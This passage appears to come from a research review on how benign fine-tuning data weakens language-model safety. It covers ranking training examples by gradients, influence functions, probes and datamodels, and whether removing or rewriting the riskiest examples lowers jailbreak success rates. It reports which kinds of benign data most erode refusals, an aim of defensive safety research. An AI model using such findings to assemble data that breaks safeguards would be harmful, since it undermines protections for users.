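| Qwen3-8B, LARF | 84.2% | 70.9% | 12.7% | 18.9% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, He and colleagues' gradients | 3.5% | 28.9% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 15.6% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, SQSD | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, LARF | 1.3% | 3.5% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
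| Llama-2-7b-Chat, He and colleagues' gradients | 22.4% | 4.4% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 11.8% |

SQSD ranked the five groups perfectly in 10 of 12 tests across three models, two datasets and two danger directions. A random ranking would do so about once in 120 tests. The gradient score of He and colleagues did so in one of six tests, and LARF in none.

SQSD probably owes part of this success to tuning. Its results depend on which saved copy of the model supplies the gradients. Wang and colleagues normally used the copy whose safety changed most along the danger direction, but switched to a lower-ranked one when the resulting scores failed to predict the damage. They switched in three of the 12 tests, all of which then came out in perfect order. Of the other nine, seven came out in perfect order, which is still far better than chance. But a company that wants to score its data before training can't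 choose the copy this way, because it doesn't have the training results yet.

The comparison may also be a little unfair to He and colleagues' method. Wang and colleagues subtracted two safe anchors, each at full weight. Anything all three anchors have in common, such as the subject of the requests, therefore lowers a matching example's score instead of cancelling out.

Each of these later studies reports that its own score did best overall, and all of them used the method of He and colleagues as a weaker baseline. The same score can also do well in one study and badly in another. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 Alpaca examples LARF rated riskiest raised its ASR on HarmBench to 39.0%, compared with 18.5% for random examples. Wang and colleagues found that LARF hardly worked on Llama-2.

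A content filter can also seem to work if researchers look only at the top of its ranking. *DataShield* ranked Dolly examples by how unsafe they looked to Llama Guard, a model that classifies harmful content. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on the top 1,000 raised its ASR on DirectHarm4 to 82.5%, compared with 37.0% for random examples. But the bottom 1,000 raised it to 66.8%, so an example that looks safe may still make a model less safe. The bottom 1,000 by the compliance score gave an ASR of only 2.0%, below the original model's 12.8%. Researchers can't tell from the ASR alone whether the model became better at refusing or learned to give replies too brief to be harmful.

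Some of the examples that the compliance score ranks highest are also somewhat questionable. One explains how to fake a fever to get out of school, and another lists quick ways to lose all one's money. Although Dolly is known as a benign dataset, it may contain a little mildly bad advice, which could be one reason a content filter is so good at finding risky examples in it.

### Removing the riskiest examples

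Fine-tuning on only the top-ranked examples shows their effect in concentrated form, but developers usually want to know whether removing them from a much larger dataset helps. *DataShield* tested this by removing the riskiest fifth of 10,000 Alpaca examples according to each of several scores. Llama 3.1's ASR on DirectHarm4 rose from 11.0% before fine-tuning to 61.8% after training on the full set. Removing a fifth by the compliance score reduced this to 32.5%, compared with 39.5% for LARF and 52.0% for He and colleagues' gradients. The experiment did not include random removal. The results for Dolly need some caution because three figures for one baseline are identical to two decimal places for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which looks like a copying error.

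Reddy and colleagues ran a much larger test with Tulu 3. They used a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to score all 939,343 examples against 43,469 unsafe answers, which took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. They removed the top 20% and called the rest SafeTulu. For comparison, they made three other versions by removing a random 20%, the 20% that a language model judged least safe, or the 20% ranked highest by He and colleagues' method. They trained three models with different seeds on each version, then attacked them with GCG. The table gives the average ASR.

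| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random removal | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| Removal by judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| Removal by He and colleagues' method | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu gave the lowest ASR in every model. In Qwen, ASR fell from 47.7% to 37.0%, the 22% relative reduction that Reddy and colleagues highlight. SafeTulu also gave the lowest ASR against a second attack, which leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns of conversation. In Qwen, that ASR fell from 43.0% to 36.3%. The models didn't consistently refuse more harmless requests, so they didn't become safer simply by refusing more of everything. However, the results don't include the models before fine-tuning, so it's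 unclear how much of the damage from Tulu 3 the filter prevented.

The judge was probably a weaker baseline than it appears. It scored each example as a whole number from 0 to 5, and ties were broken at random. In each of seven subsets of coding, maths, science and similar data, filtering by these scores removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of the examples. Reddy and colleagues take these nearly equal rates as a sign that the judge scored only surface content. But random tie-breaking would produce the same pattern if nearly all of these examples had the same low score. A rough calculation suggests that the judge's scores singled out only about 5% of Tulu 3, and that most of the other removals were random.

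A test of different removal rates on Llama 3.2 1B fits this explanation:

| Share removed | ASR, judge | ASR, SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

At 5% and 10%, the two methods differ by 1.3 points, which is less than the standard error of the judge's figures. The gradient score pulls ahead only at 20%, where the judge's ranking would no longer be informative. The gradient score may have an advantage there because it can still distinguish between examples that all look harmless.

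Gradient filtering no longer helps when it removes 40% of the data, possibly because it also removes safety training data. At 20%, it had already removed 39% of WildJailbreak and 41% of WildGuardMix, two subsets of Tulu 3 that deal with harmful requests. One of the removed WildJailbreak examples is a short refusal of a request about illegal pornography. Because SimpleLoRIF has no safe anchor, a refusal can score highly just for being about the same subject as the unsafe answers. The filter's benefit evidently outweighed this loss at 20%, but may not have at 40%.

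Reddy and colleagues then looked for what the removed examples had in common. They compared the words in removed and retained examples within each subset, so that differences between subsets would not mislead them. In NuminaMath, whose solutions often include code, the filter removed examples with Python error messages 1.71 times as often as the subset's average. In another subset, it removed simple requests for a Python function 1.74 times as often as average. In two multilingual subsets, it removed English examples more often than examples in other languages, although Hawkins and colleagues found that training on other languages often did more damage.

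The researchers suggest that direct, immediate answers may teach a model to comply, but they call these patterns "suggestive rather than established". The patterns aren't entirely consistent. In Code-Alpaca, for example, the filter removed examples with runnable code slightly less often than average, and removed general discussions of software architecture more often than average.

### Why length depends on the score

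Answer length is the clearest example of a feature whose effect on the ranking depends on the method. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, ranked examples by the inner product of each example's gradient with itself, which is large for unusual examples. More than 90% of their top-ranked examples had exceptionally short answers. When Wang and colleagues computed SQSD without scaling the weight changes, the group ranked riskiest had answers averaging 12 tokens, and the ranking no longer put the groups in the right order.

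Short answers produce large gradients mainly because a few of their tokens are hard to predict. Wang and colleagues found that the first token usually has a high loss, since the answer could begin in many ways. The end of a short answer also has a high loss, because the model gives a high probability to the text continuing. Suppose the first token has a loss of 5, the end token has a loss of 6 after a short answer but 1 after a long one, and every other token has a loss of 1. The average loss is then (5 + 1 + 1 + 6) / 4 = 3.25 for an answer of four tokens and 1.04 for an answer of 100 tokens. A larger loss tends to give a larger gradient, and so a larger inner product with any vector that points in a similar direction.

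Scaling all gradients to the same length removes this advantage, but it can create the opposite one. Suppose that every token's gradient has a component of 1 towards the harmful anchor and random noise of size 10 in unrelated directions. Averaging over *n* tokens leaves the component of 1 unchanged and reduces the noise to about 10/√*n*, so the cosine similarity with the anchor is

1 / √(1 + 100/*n*)

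The score is 0.20 for an answer of four tokens and 0.71 for one of 100. The long answer ranks much higher, although its tokens are no more harmful. He et al. limited both problems by scaling the gradients and using only the first ten tokens of each answer. The drawback is that their score ignores the rest of the answer.

Guan and colleagues corrected for length differently, by adding the logarithm of the answer's length to the logarithm of their score. A 100-token answer then ranks the same as a four-token answer whose original score is about 20 times as high. If long answers appear at the top of this list, the formula is one reason.

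With other scores, the riskiest examples are not consistently shorter. The Dolly examples that *DataShield* rates riskiest have much longer answers than those it rates safest. They also include far more brainstorming and open questions, while the safest include many classification and information-extraction tasks, which naturally have short answers. Length and type of task are therefore hard to separate here. In SafeTulu, the removed examples are 20% to 40% shorter than the retained ones in six of the 11 main subsets, 3% to 5% shorter in three, and slightly longer in two.

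Experiments that train directly on short answers don't settle the matter either. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on 100 examples with answers of fewer than four tokens and found that it became much more harmful. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 Dolly examples with answers of about three tokens, and the ASR was only 1.8%, the lowest of their five length groups. The two studies used different models, amounts of data and judges. The judge may matter a good deal, because a model trained on one-word answers tends to give one-word replies. In Guan and colleagues' example, a model asked to recommend an addictive medicine simply named a drug, and judges might disagree about whether that reply is harmful.

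### Features that come from the ranking method

The same problem can affect any feature that is common among top-ranked examples. He et al. changed only the anchor and got different features from the same dataset and model. With ten harmful examples about illegal activities as the anchor, 45 of the 100 highest-ranked Alpaca examples were requests for a list. With ten examples of hate speech, 32 of the top 100 were maths or unit-conversion questions. Someone who saw only the first ranking would form a different idea of what makes benign data dangerous than someone who saw only the second. The first anchor may well have favoured lists itself, because harmful answers about illegal activities are often numbered steps.

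A successful retraining test doesn't rule this out. For example, a dataset could have 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 are damaging. If lists make up 10% of the damaging examples and 10% of the rest, a list is no more likely to be damaging than any other example. A score might never flag a harmless example, yet catch a larger share of the damaging lists than of the other damaging examples.

| Damaging examples | Total | Share flagged | Number flagged |
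|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Other formats | 900 | 5% | 45 |

Lists make up 47% of the flagged examples, compared with 10% of the dataset. Training on the flagged examples would make the model much less safe, and removing them would probably help a little. These effects would be real, but they wouldn't show that lists are dangerous.

Researchers can partly check whether a safety ranking reflects something other than safety by ranking the same data against an unrelated anchor, such as a set of cooking instructions. If lists also rank near the top there, their place in the safety ranking is weak evidence that they damage safety. Comparing examples of the same length and task type would also remove distortions caused by those differences. Finding out whether a feature causes damage still takes a controlled ablation, such as the one He and colleagues later ran on lists. Reddy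 and colleagues propose a similar test for Tulu 3, which would remove only the NuminaMath examples with Python error messages and measure whether the attack success rate falls.

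## Influence functions and what retraining shows about them

Gradient similarity compares the updates from two examples without considering the rest of the dataset. During training, the other examples partly undo some of those updates but not others. Influence functions try to account for this by estimating, without retraining, how a trained model's behaviour would change if one training example had counted slightly more. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s for much smaller models.

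### Deriving the score

Let *J*(*θ*) be the average loss over *N* training examples, and suppose that training has found the weights that minimise it. Now give example *z* a little extra weight *ε*, so that training minimises

*J*(*θ*) + *ε* ℓ(*z*; *θ*)

At the new minimum *θ*(*ε*) the gradient is zero:

∇*J*(*θ*(*ε*)) + *ε* *g*(*z*) = 0

Differentiating with respect to *ε*, and then setting *ε* to 0, gives

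*H* · d*θ*/d*ε* + *g*(*z*) = 0, so d*θ*/d*ε* = −*H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *J*. Let *f* be a number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as the log probability of a refusal. By the chain rule, the influence of *z* on *f* is

*I*(*z*) = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

The gradient ∇*f* shows which changes in the weights would raise *f*, and −*g*(*z*) is the direction in which example *z* pushes the weights. The Hessian describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Its inverse shrinks the effect of *z* in directions where the loss curves sharply, because the other examples keep the weights from moving far, and enlarges it where the loss is nearly flat and the weights can move a long way.

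Suppose a model has only two weights, with a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second, and that raising either weight raises *f* equally. Example A pushes the first weight up with strength 1, and example B pushes the second up with strength 0.2. A plain gradient comparison scores them 1 and 0.2. The influence function divides each score by the curvature, which gives 1/10 = 0.1 for A and 0.2/0.1 = 2 for B, so B ranks first.

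Removing an example corresponds to *ε* = −1/*N*, which gives a predicted change in *f* of −*I*(*z*)/*N*. To predict the effect of removing a group, researchers add up the predicted changes for its examples.

### Approximating the Hessian

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store or invert. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC to scale influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights.

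EK-FAC treats each layer separately. Take a layer that multiplies its input *a* by a weight matrix *W*, and let *δ* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for *W* is then *δaᵀ*. If *a* and *δ* vary independently, the curvature for *W* splits into two small matrices:

*H*_*W* ≈ *A* ⊗ *S*, where *A* = E[*aaᵀ*] and *S* = E[*δδᵀ*]

The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of one matrix multiplies the whole of the other. The inverse of *A* ⊗ *S* is *A*⁻¹ ⊗ *S*⁻¹. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, storing *A* and *S* takes about 34 million numbers instead of 280 trillion for the full matrix. The independence assumption makes the estimated curvatures inaccurate, so EK-FAC keeps the directions from *A* and *S* but remeasures the curvature along each one, using the squared gradients of real examples.

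Researchers also add a constant *λ*, called damping, to the curvature in every direction, because a flat direction would otherwise require division by zero. Damping can change the ranking. With *λ* = 100, the scores in the two-weight example become 1/110 = 0.009 for A and 0.2/100.1 = 0.002 for B, so A ranks first, as it did in the plain gradient comparison.

### Assumptions that fine-tuning breaks

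*Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for explaining unsafe outputs, reports that the value of influence functions is disputed because language models rarely satisfy the assumptions these functions rely on.

The derivation assumes that training has converged to a minimum, but fine-tuning often stops well before that, after a single pass through the data. Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, note that for a model that has not converged, the formula describes the proximal Bregman response. Roughly, this is how the model would change if further training gave one example extra weight while keeping the model close to its present weights and outputs. This may be useful to know, but it is not the result of retraining from scratch.

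The formula also applies only to very small changes in the training data. Removing one example in 6,000 may be a small enough change, but removing a fifth of the examples changes the gradients and curvature the formula relies on.

Adding up individual scores ignores redundancy. Suppose a dataset has ten examples, any one of which is enough to teach a model to comply with harmful requests. Removing one of them changes nothing, so each has a score near zero. The predicted effect of removing all ten is therefore also near zero, even though the model would stop complying. If redundancy explains why the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples still did so much damage in the experiments of Guo and colleagues, additive scores would not reflect it.

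Finally, refusal has no gradient, because a judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on a sampled reply. Researchers therefore need a differentiable substitute for *f*, and usually choose the average log probability of some fixed replies. Training could make those replies less likely while the model still refuses with different wording.

### Finding planted harmful examples

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that the method mostly fails. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 20 harmful examples mixed with 20, 60 or 230 Alpaca examples. For each test request, they checked whether the top-ranked training example was harmful. DataInf and LiSSA are two ways of approximating the inverse Hessian.

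| Method | 20 benign | 60 benign | 230 benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataInf | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% |
| Gradients without the Hessian | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% |
| Similarity of hidden states | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

With 230 benign examples, picking at random would succeed 8% of the time, so two of the methods did much worse than chance. A plausible explanation is that a few benign examples with unusually large gradients ranked at the top for almost every request. Hidden-state similarity did very well at finding one harmful example, but its top 20 examples included only about half of the harmful ones for Llama-2 and 16% for Mistral.

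Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute part of the failure to damping, which fits the close agreement between LiSSA and the plain gradients. They also found that accuracy varied a good deal between checkpoints. Their most fundamental objection is that changes in weights don't track changes in behaviour. Llama-2's weights moved equally far (0.13) on benign and on harmful data, but the ASR rose by 0.24 points with the benign data and 90.71 with the harmful data. This objection seems weaker, because the influence formula multiplies the change in weights by ∇*f*, so two changes of equal size can have very different scores if they differ in direction.

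A bigger limitation is that the harmful-data test measures only how well a method recovers the labels. The harmful examples clearly caused the damage as a group, but some may have contributed far more than others, and the test doesn't measure whether a method can identify those.

### Removing bad advice

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used retraining to look for such differences. To study emergent misalignment, they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for one pass on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, ten times each. Another model scored the replies from 0 to 9, and scores below 3 counted as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, OLMo gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time.

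They built the target gradient from the fine-tuned model's own replies to these questions, weighting each reply by its score minus the average score for that question. Above-average and below-average replies therefore had weights of opposite sign, and the effect of anything they had in common, such as being in English, largely cancelled out.

They tried several ways of choosing 20% of the data to remove and trained 12 models for each, combining four initialisations with three data orders. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful content.

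| Examples removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% (EK-FAC) | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% (EK-FAC) | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20% (WildGuard) | about 45% |
| Least harmful 20% (WildGuard) | about 47% |

The influence ranking does help predict which examples cause more misalignment, though removing the most influential fifth prevents only a small part of it. Even training on the least influential 5% alone gave a misalignment rate of about 20%, compared with up to 60% for the most influential 5%. Removing mild examples probably raises the rate because they were diluting the worse ones.

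Paulo and colleagues also divided the ranking into ten equal groups and trained on each. Training on the most influential group produced a rate about 20 points higher than training on a random tenth, and the least influential group produced one about 20 points lower, with a mostly steady decline in between. Part of this difference comes from how well the models learned the task. After training on the least influential fifth, bad answers to career questions themselves fell from about 95% to just under 80%.

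Gradients from one category of test questions, such as everyday personal advice, also predicted misalignment on the other categories. This suggests that the ranking was not simply fitted to the questions used to compute the target gradient. Repeating examples to equalise the number of updates made almost no difference.

Plain gradient similarity did nearly as well as EK-FAC, so the curvature correction added little. The ranking of the data also depended on the model. Scores from the same model with different seeds had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering OLMo's data with other models' scores still helped, but usually less than filtering with OLMo's own scores.

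### Harmfulness and influence in mixed data

WildGuard may have been at a disadvantage because every example was bad advice, so Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment with half good and half bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly. Its AUC, the chance that a random bad example ranks above a random good one, was 0.9998. EK-FAC's AUC was 0.9171, but removing the 20% of examples it ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top 20%.

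This is partly because each method removes only 20 of every 100 examples, while 50 are bad. All 20 that WildGuard removes are bad, as are about 19 of the 20 that EK-FAC removes, so WildGuard removes less than one more bad example per 100. At least 30 bad examples remain with either method, and which ones remain matters more than that small difference.

The advantage reverses when researchers remove enough data to eliminate nearly all the bad examples. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then removed half of the combined data.

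| Method of choosing 6,000 examples | Bad examples left | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Probe on hidden states | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 163 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC barely beat random removal here. The number of bad examples it left in the data can't be the only reason, because the probe left nearly as many and did far better. A developer who can recognise all the bad data and train without it has little need for influence scores. Benign data that weakens refusals is a harder case, because there may be no visibly bad examples for a judge to find.

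### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, reached a much more negative conclusion about removal. They studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They trained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples from Tulu 3. As a proxy for abstention, they used the average log probability of short abstaining replies to 300 separate questions. They then ranked the training data with EK-FAC and selected 1,600 examples, or 2.5%, from each end of the ranking.

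If the scores are right, deleting the examples predicted to hurt abstention should increase it, and so should doubling the weight of those predicted to help. Neither did so reliably: the effects were unstable during training, often no larger than for random examples, and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Larger changes in weight did not consistently produce larger effects, and neither did raising the share of selected examples from 1.25% to 5%.

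The researchers then kept the same prompts but replaced the answers with abstentions. The table shows how often the models abstained on questions they should not have answered.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
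| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

"Helpful" and "harmful" here describe only the original answer's predicted effect on abstention. Rewriting either group worked better than rewriting random examples, and rewriting more examples generally had a larger effect.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. The next table shows the average of their published scores on five tests of harmful requests, where higher is safer. The score with the original data was 80.5.

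| Change to 1,600 examples | "Helpful" | "Harmful" | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 79.2 | 79.8 | 77.2 |
| Weight doubled | 78.6 | 80.0 | 79.9 |
| Rewritten as refusals | 84.9 | 81.8 | 79.7 |
| Rewritten as compliance | 45.5 | 54.9 | 54.9 |

Deleting or upweighting examples hardly changed the score, and the small differences didn't match the predictions. Rewriting answers as compliance did a lot of damage, but most of that damage also occurred when the examples were random. On this average, choosing the "harmful" group worked no better than choosing at random.

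Rewriting the "helpful" group as refusals also lowered the XSTest score from 0.516 to 0.252. XSTest checks for refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous. The researchers attribute the drop to excessive refusal, but rewriting the same examples as compliance also gave 0.252, which excessive refusal can't easily explain.

### Why the two studies disagree

One difference is the amount of data removed. Paulo and colleagues removed 20% of the data, which lowered misalignment by 5 points. If those examples all contributed equally, removing 2.5% would lower it by about 0.6 points. Even if the top 2.5% accounted for half of the effect, the change would be only 2.5 points.

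The number of runs also affects how small a difference a study can detect. By the formula given earlier for comparing two groups, 12 runs per group are enough to detect a 5-point difference if the standard deviation between runs is at most about 4.4 points. With one run per group and the same standard deviation, the difference would have to be about 17 points. Luo and colleagues fixed the data order, which removes one source of noise, but they show only one training trajectory for each selected group. They could easily have missed effects of a few points, whereas the effects of rewriting were often large enough to detect.

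The target gradients also differed. Paulo and colleagues contrasted good and bad replies from the fine-tuned model, while Luo and colleagues used only abstaining replies written by another model. Luo and colleagues' score therefore doesn't measure whether an example also makes answering more likely, a weakness it shares with He and colleagues' single-anchor ranking. Both ends of Luo and colleagues' ranking contained many questions about things that can't be known, which suggests that the score was better at finding relevant subjects than at predicting whether an example would make the model more or less likely to abstain.

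How uniform the data is probably matters at least as much. The bad-advice examples are all short answers to similar questions and push the model in roughly the same direction, so a ranking only has to sort them by how strongly they push. Tulu 3 contains maths, code, conversation and safety data, so a score has to compare examples that have little in common, and many different examples may teach the same behaviour.

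Rosser and Lee trained OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 varied examples and tried to filter out seven behaviours, including bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top 10% or 25% of the data usually worked no better than removing data at random, which suggests that removing more data doesn't solve the problem by itself. Refusal was the one clear exception. Training only on coding problems didn't teach the model to refuse, but adding back a quarter of the data, chosen by a probe or a judge, did. These experiments concern data that teaches refusal, though, and data that weakens existing refusal may behave differently.

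Nobody has yet changed these factors one at a time. Removing only 2.5% of the bad-advice data, or 20% of Tulu 3, with 12 runs in each case would show how much of the disagreement comes from the amount removed.

### What successful rewriting can show

It is tempting to conclude from the rewriting results that the original answers caused the behaviour after all, and that deletion was just too weak to reveal it. But rewriting does two things: it takes away the old answer and adds a new one. As a rough approximation,

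effect of rewriting = effect of deleting the old example + effect of adding the new one

Deleting the "helpful" safety examples lowered the average score by 1.3 points, while rewriting them as compliance lowered it by 35.0. If the two effects add, nearly 34 points of the drop come from the new answers. Replacing 1,600 harmless answers in a dataset with compliance could therefore make the model unsafe.

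The results for abstention support the same conclusion. Original answers at opposite ends of the ranking should have had opposite effects, but rewriting either group as abstentions increased abstention. The two groups have similar prompts, many of them about unanswerable questions, so the ranking seems to identify prompts where a new answer will have a large effect. Luo and colleagues warn that the influence formula doesn't predict the effect of rewriting, since the new answer has a different gradient.

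Developers could therefore use influence scores to help prevent damage by choosing which prompts should get safer answers, whether or not the existing answers did any harm. To show that an existing answer contributed to the damage, researchers would have to remove it or replace it with a neutral one, and then observe less damage.

### Influence on a concept

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the target instead of the Hessian. They replaced the log probability of particular replies with *f* = *v* · *h*, where *h* is the model's hidden state and *v* is a direction that represents a trait such as "evil". This should make the score depend less on the wording of a few replies. They tested it on four datasets, each half benign and half misaligned, including bad medical advice and wrong maths answers. Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining generally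 reduced the trait more than when an ordinary influence function ranked the examples.

They also show how this score relates to simpler ones. Replacing both the Hessian and the matrix that links hidden states in the test and training examples with the identity matrix leaves only the gradient of the training loss along *v*. Approximating that gradient by a difference in hidden states gives *v* · (*h*(*y*′) − *h*(*y*)), the same form as the compliance score in *DataShield*. These substitutions explain why the scores are related, but they don't guarantee that the scores rank examples similarly. The simplest version leaves out the model's own answer and uses only *v* · *h*(*y*′). It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for the full method, but it sometimes failed completely on the wrong maths answers.

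On OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations, the simplest version did best. Training on all the English data raised a model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples rated safest raised it to 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well. Part of the benefit may come from training on less data, because the score rose with the amount of data.

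### Production data

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a safety regression that arose by accident in the public training of OLMo 2 7B. After supervised training, the model went through preference training on 378,000 prompts, each with an accepted and a rejected answer. It then began to comply with some harmful requests if they ended with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, though it still refused them without the instruction.

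The researchers took 150 such requests and averaged the difference in hidden states between the model's new, compliant answers and its earlier refusals. They then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected answers matched this average in direction. Many of the top-ranked pairs had a harmful answer labelled as accepted and a refusal labelled as rejected.

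Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, or 8% of the data, and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. A gradient method and a language model judge achieved smaller reductions, although both did better than the probe when the fewest pairs were removed. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the same 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour by 78%. Like rewriting, swapping adds a new training signal as well as removing the old one, so the extra 15 percentage points are not evidence that the original labels did further damage.

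This is a much larger effect than most filtering experiments on varied data have found. The behaviour was narrow, and some of the training pairs taught something very close to it. The result shows that a small, identifiable part of a production dataset can cause most of a regression. But these pairs contained openly harmful requests, so the result may not hold for benign data.

### From influential examples to influential features

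To find out what makes examples influential, Paulo and colleagues looked at their highest-ranked career advice and found much of it absurd. One answer recommended a certificate in typewriting to a paralegal who wanted to learn programming. The lowest-ranked advice was often merely poor, such as a beginner's course for an engineer with 14 years of experience. A language model rated all the examples for wrongness, overconfidence, potential harm, subtlety and the user's vulnerability. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting them by EK-FAC. Answer length and training loss predicted little or nothing.

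A common next step is to average the scores of all examples that share a feature. Kou and colleagues did this for maths and found that harder problems had higher average influence on both maths and coding ability. But averaging brings confounding back, even if every individual score is exactly right. Suppose influence depends only on whether an answer gives direct instructions, with a score of 5 if it does and 1 if it doesn't, and that 80% of lists give direct instructions but only 20% of other answers do. Lists would then average 4.2 and other answers 1.8, even though the list format itself has no effect on influence.

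| Format | With instructions | Without instructions | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 |
| Other answers | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 |

Lists look more than twice as influential, although the list format has no effect. Stratifying by whether an answer gives instructions would yield the correct difference of zero. This adjustment is much more practical with thousands of scored examples than with six datasets, though it still requires the right confounders and enough overlap. The large number of examples can also create false confidence, because all the scores come from one trained model and one target gradient, and any bias in that gradient affects them all.

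Kowal and colleagues ran into the overlap problem when they grouped examples by features that a sparse autoencoder had found in a model's hidden states. In data containing extremist opinions, the most influential feature concerned the history of slavery and race relations. Almost all the examples with this feature came from the misaligned half of the data, so the scores could not be used to determine whether the subject mattered or only the opinions that accompanied it.

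The choice of ranking can also change the answer. Xiao and Aranguri grouped preference pairs by which of 20 language models had written the accepted answer, then used four rankings to find the four models with the largest share of top-ranked answers. Each ranking picked a different set of models. Removing every pair that involved the best of these sets reduced the harmful behaviour by 84%. A fair test would compare this result with dropping four models at random, which would remove about 37% of the pairs if all 20 models wrote equally many answers.

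Retraining on data with a different mix of features doesn't fully solve the problem either. Kou and colleagues replaced easy maths problems with hard ones and hard coding problems with easy ones. Accuracy on a 30-question maths competition rose from 10% to 20%, a gain of three correct answers. Hard problems also tend to have longer solutions and more formal notation, so even a larger gain wouldn't show that difficulty was responsible.

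A more direct approach is to score two versions of the same example. Kou and colleagues estimate the influence of one sentence by deleting it from a training answer and calculating how much the score changes. Researchers could similarly compare the scores of a list and a paragraph that contain the same advice. The prompt and most of the content would stay fixed, so topic couldn't explain the difference. This would take little compute and could help researchers choose which edits to test, but the difference in scores would still depend on the same Hessian and stand-in for refusal, so they would need to check it by training on both versions.

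## Datamodels: predicting behaviour from which data were included

An influence function predicts the result of retraining without actually retraining. To build a datamodel, researchers instead retrain many times on random subsets of the data, then fit a regression that predicts the trained model's behaviour from which data each run included. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for image classifiers. The method doesn't need gradients, a Hessian or the assumption that training has converged, but its drawback is that it requires many training runs. The predicted behaviour can be anything researchers can measure on a finished model, including a judge's verdicts.

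### Fitting the regression

For each run *j*, the researchers draw a random fraction of the training examples, usually half, train a model on them and record an outcome *yⱼ*. Let *xᵢⱼ* be 1 if run *j* contained example *i* and 0 if it didn't. A linear datamodel predicts

*ŷⱼ* = *w*₀ + Σᵢ *wᵢ* *xᵢⱼ*

and the best weights over *m* runs are those that minimise

(1/*m*) Σⱼ (*yⱼ* − *ŷⱼ*)² + *λ* Σᵢ |*wᵢ*|

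The weight *wᵢ* is the predicted change in the outcome from adding example *i*, and the predicted effect of removing a group of examples is minus the sum of their weights. The second term pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that any one outcome depends on few examples. Ilyas and colleagues got better predictions from 10,000 runs with this term than from 300,000 runs without it.

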